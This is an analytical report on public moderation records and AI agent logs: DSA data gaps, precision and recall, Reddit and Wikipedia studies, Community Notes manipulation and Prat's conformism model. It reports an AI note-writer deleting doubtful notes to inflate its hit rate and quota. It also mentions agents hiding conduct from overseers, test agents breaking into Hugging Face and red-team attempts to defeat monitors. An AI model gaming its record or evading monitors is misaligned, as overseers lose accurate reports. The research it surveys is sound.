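| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
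|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The reports of Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest roughly match the database. YouTube's report has more than 170 times as many actions as the database. For Snapchat, which did well against the Santa Clara Principles, the two counts differ by a factor of nearly 30. Snapchat may have filed some decisions under a different heading, because the database has 1.76 million of its decisions prompted by users' notices and its report has about 3,000. But all of its statements in the database total only 2.45 million, so relabelling can't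 explain the whole gap.

The auditors don't know what caused the gaps. Platforms may count actions differently, interpret the law differently or make mistakes. Comparing the two sources can't show which is more accurate, or reveal actions missing from both. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* is part of a line of work that would also check both sources against the platforms' internal data, a stronger test that outsiders can't run without the companies' help.

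LinkedIn and Snapchat usually filed statements on the day of the decision, while X had a median delay of 31 days and filed nothing on 52 days. The database is therefore a poor way to follow events on X as they happen. Even basic figures like user counts can be strange. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

The templates haven't removed contradictions, but they have made them much easier to find. Nobody could have made the table above from a single report, however detailed.

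### Why the same total can describe two different platforms

Even if all of these counts were correct, they wouldn't show how well a platform moderates. For example, two platforms could each remove 10,000 posts in a month. On the first, 12,000 posts broke the rules, and 9,000 of the removals were right. On the second, 100,000 posts broke the rules, and 5,000 of the removals were right.

Two measures separate them. Precision is the share of removals that were right, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform removed:

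$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct removals}}{\text{all removals}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct removals}}{\text{all posts that broke the rules}}$$

| | First platform | Second platform |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct removals | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong removals | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Rule-breaking posts left up | 3,000 | 95,000 |
| Precision | 90% | 50% |
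| Recall | 75% | 5% |

The second platform removes as many permitted posts as prohibited ones and misses nearly all the prohibited content. A transparency report that gives only the first row leaves this out, and the two platforms look identical.

Accuracy, the share of all posts that a platform treats correctly, doesn't help much. If each platform hosts 10 million posts, the first makes 4,000 mistakes and the second 100,000, so their accuracies are 99.96% and 99%. Both figures are high because most posts break no rule, and leaving them alone counts as correct. The same effect probably explains how Facebook could report a rounded accuracy of 100% for its automated tools alongside a recall of 52%.

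A reader needs two more figures, precision and recall, to tell the platforms apart, and both can be estimated from fairly small samples. To estimate precision, reviewers could recheck 200 randomly chosen removals from each platform. They would find about 180 correct on the first and about 100 on the second. To estimate recall, they would also need a random sample of posts that are still up. Among 10,000 of these from each platform, they would find about three that broke the rules on the first and about 95 on the second, and could then estimate how many such posts remain in total. The report should also identify who did the checking, since a platform that checks its own decisions may repeat its mistakes.

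Appeals are a weaker substitute. Over two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*. Those roughly 50 million reversals helped the people concerned, but 30% isn't the error rate of all decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case and many never appeal. Appeals against removals also leave out posts that a platform should have removed but didn't.

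The EU template does ask for precision and recall, but only for automated tools, not for the platform's moderation as a whole. If a program misses a post and a human moderator later removes it, the program's recall falls even though the platform caught the post. This may partly explain some odd results. YouTube reported a recall of 0.9996 for advertisements but 0.0015 for users' content, which taken literally means that its tools catch three in every 2,000 violations in that content. Most of the other platforms reported values above 0.85. Readers can't reliably rank platforms by these figures without knowing how each company estimated the number of violations.

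Totals of agents' actions have the same problem. The online shop's reversal rate of about 1.2% includes only mistakes that customers complained about. To estimate precision, the shop could compare a random sample of cancellations with what the customers had asked for. To estimate recall, it would have to sample customers' requests, including those where the agent cancelled nothing. The mistake of 3 March would count in both, because the agent cancelled the glasses wrongly and failed to cancel the kettle. If an operator reports that its overseers blocked 10,000 actions, readers need to know how many of those were harmful and how many harmful actions went through. The same is true of the incident counts that AI companies disclose.

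## Do people trust a system more when they can see its record?

Platforms and communities often publish records in the hope that people will trust them more. More trust is good only if the platform or community deserves it. If a log made people trust careless moderators as much as careful ones, it would make those people easier to mislead.

Suppose the online shop could use either of two agents, one that opens each order before cancelling it and one that guesses. Customers who see no records have little reason to trust one more than the other. A useful log would raise their trust in the careful agent and lower it in the one that guesses. If it raised trust in both equally, it would reassure customers without helping them tell the agents apart. An experiment can distinguish these outcomes only if it includes both good and bad systems, or at least right and wrong decisions. Many studies on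 this subject never check which decisions were right.

Most of these studies also test explanations sent to the person affected, which are narrower than a public log. The results might not carry over to strangers reading a log, who know much less about a removed post than the user who wrote it and may not share that user's interest in what happened to it.

### Explanations for the person affected

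Reddit doesn't automatically tell users when a moderator removes their post, and only some subreddits explain why. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 users a few hours after their posts were removed. About 37% didn't understand why their post was gone, 29% were frustrated, and only 18% thought the removal was appropriate. One user didn't mind the removal but wrote that "it's not ok that I didn't get informed".

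About 40% of the users said they had received an explanation, and those who did were more likely to consider the removal fair. The standardised coefficient was 0.38, where 0 means no association, after the researchers accounted for age, education, gender and experience on Reddit. The link with willingness to post again was much weaker, at 0.09. Among users who got an explanation, those who learned something new from it rated the removal as fairer. Whether users thought a person or a bot had written the explanation made no detectable difference.

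Users who had read the subreddit's rules were less likely to consider the removal of their post fair, although the paper's abstract states the opposite. The finding surprised the researchers, but someone who reads the rules, tries to follow them and still has a post removed has more reason to complain.

The survey can't show whether explanations helped users judge removals more accurately, because the researchers didn't check whether the removals were justified. As outsiders, they didn't know each community's norms well enough to do so. A polite explanation might make a wrong removal seem fair too.

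*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) looked at behaviour instead, using a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received explanations had lower odds of having later posts removed, and explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. According to a later paper by Jhaver, these users also posted less afterwards, whereas users in the survey who got an explanation had been slightly more willing to post again. Survey answers given a few hours after a removal may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour over the following months.

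Fewer removals are good for moderators, but we can't tell from them why users changed. Some probably learned the rule, and others may have learned how to get past the filter. People may also learn from the removal itself. A University of Florida study found that removals can reduce later rule violations and improve the quality of posts (Alsup, 2026, *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*).

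### Who explains, and at what length

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined what Reddit users did after getting a removal message, using 11.8 million messages that bots and moderators posted between 2021 and 2025. Every user in the data got a message, so the study can compare kinds of explanation but can't show what users would have done without one.

The researchers wanted to know whether users withdrew, kept breaking rules, or carried on posting without further trouble. They measured withdrawal, which they call self-censorship, from the change in a user's posting:

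$$\text{log ratio} = \log\left(\frac{N_{\text{after}}}{N_{\text{before}} + 1}\right)$$

*N* is the number of posts in a fixed period before or after the removal, and the 1 is the removed post. They turned this ratio into a probability of self-censorship, which reaches one half when posting falls to about 16% of its earlier level. They counted a user as complying if the user neither withdrew like this nor had an unusually high share of later posts removed.

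The average probability of compliance was 0.045 higher after a message from a bot than after one from a moderator's personal account, and 0.078 higher than after one from a "modteam" account, which speaks for the whole team without naming anyone. Users were most likely to withdraw after hearing from a modteam account. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a bot's message seems impersonal and rule-bound, while a message from a nameless team makes users feel they can't appeal. That is plausible, but they had no data on what users thought.

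Another possible reason is that bots handle easier cases. More than half of the bots' messages were about account problems, such as low karma or a new account, compared with about 15% of the messages from personal accounts. A newcomer who waits a week and posts again counts as complying, even though nothing was wrong with the original post. The bots' advantage persisted within each category of violation and was larger for harmful content, so the mix of categories can't be the whole explanation. But moderators may well leave the clear-cut cases within each category to bots.

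Longer explanations were associated with more rule-breaking afterwards, especially when the original post was harmful, while explanations that used more causal reasoning were associated with less of it. Giving a reason therefore seems better than writing at length, but the evidence is weak because most users had no further removals, and moderators may write their longest messages to people they already find difficult.

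### What bystanders do

Reddit moderators often explain a removal in a public comment under the post, which is closer to a public log because other people in the discussion can read it. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2024) studied how these explanations affected bystanders, using 85.5 million posts from r/AskReddit and r/science over 13 months. It matched users who had commented in a discussion containing a removal explanation in June 2022 with users who hadn't but had similar earlier activity, karma, removal rates and vocabulary.

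Over the next six months, the bystanders posted more than the matched users, and comments made up a larger share of their posts. The quality of their posts didn't detectably improve. The estimated effect on the share of their submissions that moderators removed was 0.000 on r/AskReddit and 0.001 on r/science.

The increase in activity may be partly due to how the two groups were chosen. The researchers couldn't see who had read an explanation, so they counted everyone who commented in the same discussion, including people who might have left before the explanation appeared. These users were all active in June, while the matched users only had to have posted at some point in the previous six months, so some of them may have already lost interest in the subreddit. The large number of posts doesn't solve this problem, and the month's data contained only 636 explanations.

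A public explanation can also embarrass the person it concerns. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, an online discussion of the 32-million-post study, one forum moderator said their team avoids public notices because people hate being shamed publicly even more than being moderated. A private explanation avoids this, but bystanders learn nothing from it.

Making a moderator visible may also discourage other users from stepping in, because their own efforts seem unnecessary, according to *Do You Care Who Flagged This Post?* (Bhandari, Ozanne and colleagues, 2021). Something similar could happen with agents. If the shop's log shows that an overseer approved every refund, the staff who read it may check the refunds less carefully.

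### Readers of Wikipedia's histories

Researchers have used Wikipedia to test how an open record affects people with no personal stake in it. In *Can You Ever Trust a Wiki?*, Kittur, Suh and Chi (2008) showed people articles with a graphic summarising each one's editing history. One version of each graphic suggested that the article had been stable lately and that an experienced editor had made the last change. The other suggested recent upheaval and an anonymous last editor, though the article itself was the same. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the article belonged in a collection of trustworthy articles.

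The 127 participants gave 433 ratings of eight articles, including "Volcano", "Abortion" and "Disk defragmenter". The favourable history raised trust and the unfavourable one lowered it, compared with ratings from a separate group that saw no history. The effect of showing a history therefore depended on what it contained.

However, the histories changed ratings by about as much for good articles as for weaker ones. Participants gave better ratings to the articles that Wikipedia's reviewers had graded more highly, but judging by the paper's test statistics, the manipulated history accounted for roughly three times as much of the variation in ratings as this difference in quality. Readers are right to give weight to an accurate history, but they will probably also believe a bad article's history if somebody has made it look good.

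The participants also had to study the graphic to answer the researchers' questions, such as who had made the last edit. Most people who look something up on Wikipedia have no such reason to examine an article's history.

A follow-up used real histories, shown in WikiDashboard, a tool that let readers explore an article's editing history and its authors' other activity. Pirolli, Wollny and Suh (2009), in *So you know you're getting the best possible information*, found that using the tool made people judge articles and authors as more credible. This was the largest effect they measured. The tool also made articles that a Wikipedia project on scepticism had identified as doubtful seem more credible, according to *Two published studies of WikiDashboard show that transparency impacts perceived trustworthiness* (2009), a summary by PARC, the research centre that developed the tool.

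PARC concluded that "Transparency breeds trust" and compared readers to car buyers, who want a vehicle's history as well as its price. But buyers use the history to avoid bad cars, so histories that made every car seem better would be of little use to them. An article that interests sceptics may be an accurate account of a dubious subject, such as astrology, and then the extra trust could be deserved. A stronger test would put known errors into some articles and check whether readers who could see the history trusted those articles less.

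Publishing edit histories hasn't ended distrust of Wikipedia. *Templates and Trust-o-meters* (Kuznetsov, Novotny and colleagues, 2022) describes a persistent lack of trust in Wikipedia's content and tests a "Trust Gauge" for its articles. A moderator of the forum Hacker News, dang, argues that a moderation log won't create trust where none exists.

### When a record lowers trust

A record can also reveal something its subject would rather hide. Park and De Freitas (2026), in *Automated Comment Moderation Enhances Social Media Advertising Performance*, tested this with an advertisement for a hair dryer from an invented brand. The comments below it included crude attacks on the brand, which the brand either left up or hid. Half of the 800 participants, recruited as women in the United States, also saw a section for hidden replies, modelled on a feature of X. It listed any comments the brand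 had hidden, or showed that there were none. Participants then rated their trust in the brand and in the platform out of 100.

| What participants saw | Trust in the brand | Trust in the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks visible, no information about hiding | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Attacks hidden, no information about hiding | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| Attacks visible, page states that nothing is hidden | 52.3 | 51.2 |
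| Attacks hidden by the brand, page reveals them | 41.1 | 40.9 |

Hiding the attacks raised trust in the brand by about 9 points as long as nobody could find out. When the page revealed what the brand had done, trust was 11 points lower than if the brand had left the attacks up. The platform lost trust too, even though it disclosed the hiding. Park and De Freitas suggest that people may blame it for letting brands hide comments at all.

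The paper describes this as transparency backfiring, which is true for the brand's sales, since intentions to buy fell too. But the record was useful to readers, who learned from it that the brand had hidden criticism and trusted the brand less as a result.

Telling participants that the brand hadn't removed anything also raised their trust in it by about seven points, even though they read the same attacks on the same hair dryer. This was nearly as much as the brand gained by secretly hiding the attacks. An honest operator might benefit in the same way from a log that shows no deleted entries, if readers have good reason to believe the log is complete.

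Participants' reactions also depended on what the brand had hidden. In another experiment, with 1,173 participants, the hidden comments were obscene but unrelated to the brand. Revealing them didn't cause a backlash, and trust in the brand was slightly higher overall when it had hidden them.

Announcing a general policy was much safer for the brand than showing a list of what it had hidden. Park and De Freitas showed 1,177 people the brand's profile page, and some of them saw an announcement on it that the brand hid comments containing harmful language. The brand was again hiding attacks on itself, but this time nobody could look at them. Hiding the attacks raised average trust from 53.2 to 59.5, and the announcement didn't significantly reduce this benefit. A company that only wants to look trustworthy therefore has a reason to publish its policy and keep the record private. Similarly, "a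 person reviews all large refunds" would probably reassure the shop's customers more than a log showing that the person approved each refund within two seconds.

These effects may be smaller in practice. Participants saw the hidden replies without clicking anything, whereas TikTok users have to scroll to the end of the comments to find them. The experiments also used only one product, and almost all the participants were women.

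Even a record that reveals nothing improper can lower trust if it has enough detail. In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec studied students on an online course who graded each other's work. An algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for biased graders. Some students saw only their final grade, some also got an explanation of the adjustment, and some got the explanation plus the original grades and the calculation. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less if they saw only the grade or if they saw everything, but not if they got just the grade and the explanation. Among students who got the grade they expected, the amount of information made no difference.

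Students may have seen from the original grades that their classmates disagreed about the work, which is a fair reason to trust the final grade less. The experiment measured trust and not whether each grade was right, so we can't tell from it whether the fuller record confused students or informed them, or whether a moderate amount of information is best.

### Do people notice an agent's mistakes?

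AI agents often show users a plan before they act, or a list of steps as they work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju, 2025) tested how this affects trust. In a simulated environment, 248 people used a language model agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. The researchers varied how much users could intervene in the planning and in the execution.

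The agent worked well when the plan was good and users were involved where necessary in carrying it out. But users trusted plans that looked plausible, even when they shouldn't have. They could have caught mistakes by reading the plan, but often it reassured them instead.

The shop's mistake would have been especially hard to catch by reviewing the plan. "Find the customer's orders, cancel the kettle, confirm the cancellation" is a good plan. The agent erred later, when it mistook order 2057 for the kettle. A customer who approved the plan would have felt involved and still lost her glasses. Current agents make fewer mistakes than those in the experiment, but this might make the remaining mistakes harder to notice, because users get used to approving plans that work.

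Experiments on language models' written answers give clearer evidence, because researchers know which answers are wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. People relied more on the model's answers when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers if the model also gave sources, or if its explanation contradicted itself. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the answer was no more accurate.

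This is a problem for anyone who hopes to earn deserved trust by publishing transcripts, because transcripts contain a lot of explanation. On 3 March, for example, the shop's agent reasoned that the customer probably meant her newer order. A reader might find that sensible, particularly among several pages of equally sensible text.

Sources and contradictions probably helped Kim's participants by giving them something to check. The shop's log could do the same by showing the customer's request next to the contents of the order the agent cancelled. A reader who sees "kettle" beside "set of glasses" can spot the mistake without deciding whether the agent's reasoning sounds convincing.

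## How do public records get gamed?

People trusted the hair-dryer brand more when the page included a statement that the brand had hidden no comments. A less honest brand would want to show the same statement, so people have a reason to manipulate a record that earns trust.

Some people game a public record by reading it to learn how to break the rules unnoticed. Others change their recorded behaviour to look good because they expect strangers to read about them. Others handle the awkward part where it won't be recorded. No single change to a record works against all three. For example, more detail makes a false impression harder to keep up, but it also teaches rule-breakers more and gives people more reason to settle things in private.

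### Evading the rules

In 2012 Instagram blocked searches for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders. Users switched to misspellings, such as "thyghgapp" for "thighgap", and these became more elaborate over time. Users could tell that a tag was blocked without a log of Instagram's decisions, because searching for it returned nothing.

A public log could help people learn faster how to evade moderation. One Reddit entry gave "Matched: 'tren'" as the reason for a removal, so anyone who reads it can see which letters to avoid. The English-language Wikipedia hides the patterns used by some of its edit filters (programs that flag or block suspicious edits) so that persistent vandals can't read them and word their edits to avoid them.

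Without a before-and-after comparison, the claim that publishing a moderation log helps rule-breakers is mostly assertion. The claim is plausible for filters that match fixed words, but less convincing where a person judges each post, because a spammer learns nothing new from an entry like "spam post".

### Looking good, or going elsewhere

On the English-language Wikipedia, an account needs 500 edits and 30 days' membership before it can edit articles on some of the most disputed subjects. Some people reach 500 by making hundreds of trivial edits. The software counts these like any others, but a person who opens the account's history can usually see what happened, and an administrator can withdraw the permission.

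Records that cover only certain dates are even easier to game. Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) describes how American investment funds had to disclose their holdings every six months. Managers could rearrange the portfolio just before the disclosure date and change it back afterwards, which the industry calls "window dressing". A list of every trade would have exposed this.

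People can also keep their conduct out of the record, as Facebook's German report left out complaints made through its ordinary reporting button. In 2009 somebody leaked the archive of a private mailing list on which a group of Wikipedia editors had coordinated their edits about Eastern Europe. The public edit histories were accurate, but they didn't include the emails, so several of the editors had seemed to reach the same view independently. Wikipedia's committee for serious disputes sanctioned several of them that December.

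### Community Notes as a test of openness

X's Community Notes is almost fully open. Volunteers write short notes to go under misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X publishes the code that decides which notes everyone sees, and it releases the notes and ratings after 48 hours. An attacker can therefore run much of the system on their own computer.

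The code doesn't simply count votes. It looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree with each other, using the formula

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where *r̂* is the rating, from 0 to 1, that the program expects user *u* to give note *n*. The average rating is μ, and *i*ᵤ measures how generous the user is. The terms *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the user and the note on one scale of viewpoint, which typically corresponds to political orientation. If only one side likes a note, the product of these two terms accounts for its good ratings. If both sides like it, the product can't, and the note's own score, *i*ₙ, has to rise. X shows a note to everyone if this score exceeds about 0.40 and the note passes some further checks.

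In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) worked out how to fake this agreement. Four of them work on Community Notes at X. They trained a small model to predict a note's position and score from its text. Then they simulated 100 accounts, each of which rated 100 existing notes as a person with a chosen viewpoint would. X's program spread these accounts across the scale from −0.4 to 0.4. Accounts from both sides could then praise the same note, and the program would count this as agreement between opponents.

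The researchers estimated that attackers could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold using fewer than ten ratings each. That estimate assumes attackers can take any viewpoint from −1 to 1. It falls to 7.0% within the range that the simulated accounts reached. Fewer than ten ratings weren't enough to push any note that the system already scored as unhelpful over the threshold, so the risk is mainly with notes that have middling scores.

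An attack with ten accounts would cost about $30.50, nearly all of it for phone plans, because X requires a phone number. Preparing the public data to train the prediction model would cost at most $20. The attackers act as evaders when they study the ratings, and then they build a respectable-looking record of their own.

Accounts trying to raise a note's score might even rate it low. With users' viewpoints held fixed, the scoring program in effect fits a straight line to the note's ratings, plotted against viewpoint, and takes the line's value at viewpoint zero as the note's score. Suppose everyone who likes a note sits at −0.5. A low rating from an account at −1 tilts the line upwards and raises its value at zero. Someone scanning the public ratings for suspicious support would mistake this account for an opponent.

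X has since added a defence that the team developed. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, and the program now recalculates each note's score using only those requested ratings. If the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X doesn't show the note. Attackers can't easily choose which notes X will ask them to rate. But the study doesn't report how well the defence works against real attackers, and its estimates leave out X's other safeguards, some of which look for accounts that keep rating the same notes.

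Other attackers don't need the data. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters. Some were "bad raters" who marked down any note they thought good enough to appear. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, only unhelpful notes appeared. The code normally removes raters who often disagree with the final verdicts, but by then the bad raters had changed the verdicts. The bad raters hadn't coordinated, and keeping the code secret wouldn't have stopped them.

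Recruiting 12% of all raters would be hard on a system as large as X's. But even in the simulations with only honest raters, the program failed to show more than 40% of helpful notes, so when a helpful note never appears, a reader can't easily tell whether somebody suppressed it.

Both studies used simulations, so they can't show how often people manipulate notes on X. They do suggest that openness is a reasonable tradeoff here, because it made one attack easier but also let outsiders find the weakness and help fix it.

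### AI writers with a record to protect

X has let AI systems write Community Notes since September 2025, although people still rate the notes. In an early count by Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the visible notes each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3%, according to Indicator. X's own team runs the largest, the Community Writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that it wrote 52% of the notes X displayed in June.

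X decides how many notes an AI writer may submit from its recent record:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{helpful notes} - \text{unhelpful notes}}{\text{all notes}}$$

Notes with fewer than ten ratings and no verdict don't count. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500.

The Community Writer checks its ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Miller and colleagues explain that this saves volunteers' time, but it also improves the writer's record. Deleted notes still count in the total, but they appear not to be subtracted as unhelpful notes are. Suppose a writer submits 100 notes, of which 20 turn out helpful and 10 unhelpful. Its hit rate is 10% (20 minus 10, divided by 100). If it deletes those ten before they are judged unhelpful, the rate rises to 20% and its daily limit goes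 up tenfold.

Deletion can also mislead people who compare writers. Miller and colleagues deal with this by counting deleted notes as low quality. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* uses a "verdict success rate", the share of notes that raters found helpful, among those that reached a final verdict. Over the first seven months, this rate was 88.8% for AI and 68.5% for people. A measure like this favours any writer that withdraws its doubtful notes before they reach a verdict.

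There is better evidence that raters like AI-written notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On average, raters on the left, centre and right all rated the AI's notes higher. X displayed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human notes, partly because AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. Late notes get fewer ratings, which lowers their scores. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher than the human notes, at 0.21 against 0.18.

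None of this shows that the notes were more accurate. One of the Community Writer's two writing models learned from data on what people had found helpful. This should make its notes more accurate if raters can recognise a correct note, but otherwise it may only make them more agreeable.

### Why a visible choice can be a worse choice

Prat shows that a record can make decisions worse even if every entry is true. In the model, neither the employer nor the adviser knows whether the adviser is able. The employer wants to find out, while the adviser only wants to seem able, because that affects whether they keep the job. Prat distinguishes the employer's information about the adviser's choice from information about its result.

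Suppose the adviser has to choose between options A and B, and A is right 70% of the time. Half of all advisers are able and always see which option is right. The other half are weak and see it 80% of the time. Out of 100 able advisers, 70 see A and 30 see B. Out of 100 weak ones, 38 see B, 24 of them correctly and 14 by mistake.

| | Able advisers | Weak advisers | Share who are able |
|---|---|---|---|
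| See A | 70 | 62 | 53% |
| See B | 30 | 38 | 44% |

Of the 68 advisers who see B, 54 are right, or 79%, so they should choose B. But if the employer sees only the choice, choosing B makes an adviser look weak, because weak advisers see B more often. An adviser who sees B will therefore choose A. Once everyone does this, the employer learns nothing about who is able, and anyone who chose B would still risk looking weak. The decisions are right 70% of the time, compared with 90% if all advisers had followed what they saw.

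Now suppose the employer also learns which option was right. If advisers follow what they see, 180 of the 200 are right, and 100 of those 180 (56%) are able. All 20 who are wrong are weak. An adviser who sees B and chooses it has a 79% chance of being right, so the employer will, on average, put the chance that they are able at 44%. If they choose A, they have only a 21% chance of being right and that average falls to 11%, so they now do better by choosing B.

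Showing results doesn't always solve the problem. Prat's own example works like this. Suppose reviewers look for disguised spam, and half of all posts are spam. Half of the reviewers are able, meaning they always recognise spam but can only guess about clean posts. The other half are weak and guess about every post. The employer sees each decision and whether the post was actually spam.

If a post was spam, a reviewer who flagged it has a 67% chance of being an able reviewer, and one who let it through has no chance. If the post was clean, the chance is 50% either way. Flagging never makes a reviewer look worse than letting a post through, so everyone flags everything and is right half the time. If the employer saw only whether each decision was right, and not what the decision was, reviewers would follow their own judgement and be right 62.5% of the time.

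Spotting spam is much stronger evidence of a reviewer's ability than clearing a post, so reviewers have a reason to flag too many posts. This problem goes away if able reviewers wrongly see spam in no more than a quarter of clean posts, because a false alarm then damages a reviewer's reputation enough to deter excessive flagging.

Prat concludes that "conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure". The more likely an employer is to learn the results of an employee's choices, the more of those choices the employer can see without encouraging conformism. This favours publishing decisions once people can judge how they turned out. Prat notes that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government has implemented it.

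### What changed at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, provides a rare before-and-after test of how public records affect behavior. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to prepare the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, most members learned that staff had kept written transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay, and from then on members expected the public to read what they said.

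Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, had warned that publishing transcripts of its interest-rate meetings would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compared the four years before the Fed agreed to publish them with the four years after, and found that the meetings became more scripted. In the discussion of interest rates, members spoke about 30% more words and used 45% more numbers, but they asked 29% fewer questions and spoke 16% fewer times.

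Some of this may have had other causes. The economy changed, and staff began to lightly edit the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed short remarks. So the researchers also compared newer members with experienced ones at the same meetings, because newer members have more of a reputation to build and publication should affect them more.

Publication seems to have made newer members both better prepared and more conformist. When they presented their views of the economy, which they could prepare in advance, they used more figures and covered more topics. In the interest-rate discussion, where they had to respond to Greenspan's proposal, they spoke up less often, stayed closer to the topics others raised and used less dissenting language.

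Hansen and colleagues weighed the two effects by measuring how much each member's topics influenced what other members later discussed. Newer members became more influential, especially with Greenspan. They conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. This is encouraging, but the study didn't measure whether interest rate decisions improved.

Members may also have moved some disagreement into private talks. Greenspan used to visit the other governors, who work in the same buildings in Washington, in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Calomiris (2020) argues that members negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. Governors cast only four of the committee's 76 dissenting votes from 1994 to 2013, down from more than half between 1957 and 1993. The timing fits the publication of transcripts, but votes were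 already public, so publishing transcripts can't be the whole explanation. Private talks probably don't explain the study's main results, which were stronger among the presidents of the regional banks, most of whom work far from Washington.

### When agents face the same pressure

Training can affect an AI agent in the same way that wanting to seem able affects Prat's adviser, even if the agent has no such wish. Suppose that when the online shop's customers have two open orders and cancel one, 70% mean the newer one. The developer hires people to rate the agent's log entries, which show the order it cancelled but not the customer's message. The raters know the usual pattern, so they will tend to give lower ratings when the agent cancels the older order. If the developer trains the agent on these ratings, the agent may learn to cancel the newer order even when the message mentions a kettle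 that is in the older one. The effect would be weaker if the ratings took later complaints into account.

Prat's model doesn't fit if nobody uses the log to train the agent, rate it or decide which version to keep. Also, the employer in the model can't pay by results and has to infer ability from the adviser's work, whereas a developer can score results directly and test the same agent on a thousand orders with known answers. If the agent still conforms, the fault is in how the developer scores it, and the developer can correct that.

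This is harder when results take years to appear or when people disagree about them. For example, the quotas of AI writers on Community Notes depend on verdicts, which are the opinions of raters who may share a mistaken expectation. Raters on both sides could reject an accurate note that surprises them, and an AI writer trained on their ratings would produce fewer notes like it. X could test for this by having experts check the accuracy of a random sample of notes, including some that raters rejected.

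Some AI agents have hidden their conduct from overseers, and a transcript can be false, so information about outcomes also needs to come from a source the agent doesn't control.

People who oversee agents may refuse too many requests to protect their own reputations, because the log may show the results of only some of their decisions. If an overseer at a shop approves a refund that turns out to be fraudulent, everyone can see the mistake. But if they refuse a refund, nobody learns whether the claim was honest unless the customer complains and someone investigates. The shop could check for this by investigating a random sample of refused refunds as carefully as the approved ones that turn out to be fraudulent.

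## What do AI agents' logs contain today, and how have they served in investigations?

The records that operators keep of their agents' actions vary widely, and outsiders rarely get to read them. The best public evidence of how useful these records are comes from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI with more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts.

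### Three ways to watch an agent

Two years earlier, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Visibility into AI Agents* that governing agents requires information about who uses them, where, how and why. They assessed three ways to get it. An agent identifier shows the other party that they are dealing with an agent, and perhaps which one. Real-time monitoring analyses the agent's activity as it happens, and an activity log records it for later. They recommended further study of all three before anyone adopts them, partly because they could harm privacy.

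The company that runs an agent can usually see everything it produces, while the provider of a tool sees only the requests that reach that tool. In the shop example, the payment company would see the €64 refund but no mention of the kettle. The company running the agent may also decide not to keep users' messages, to protect their privacy, in which case nobody has a complete record.

Logs are most useful for harms that build up slowly. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens and interviews job applicants, decides whom to hire and later assesses their performance. If the agent is biased, each rejection may still look normal to someone watching in real time. The bias may become apparent only when someone compares many decisions, perhaps from several companies.

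Of the three measures, real-time monitoring seems to have advanced furthest among the large developers. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have internal systems that monitor their agents. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published the results of a three-week attempt to defeat Anthropic's system. In October, it published the results of a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's. Both attempts found new weaknesses.

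### A proposed format for the entries

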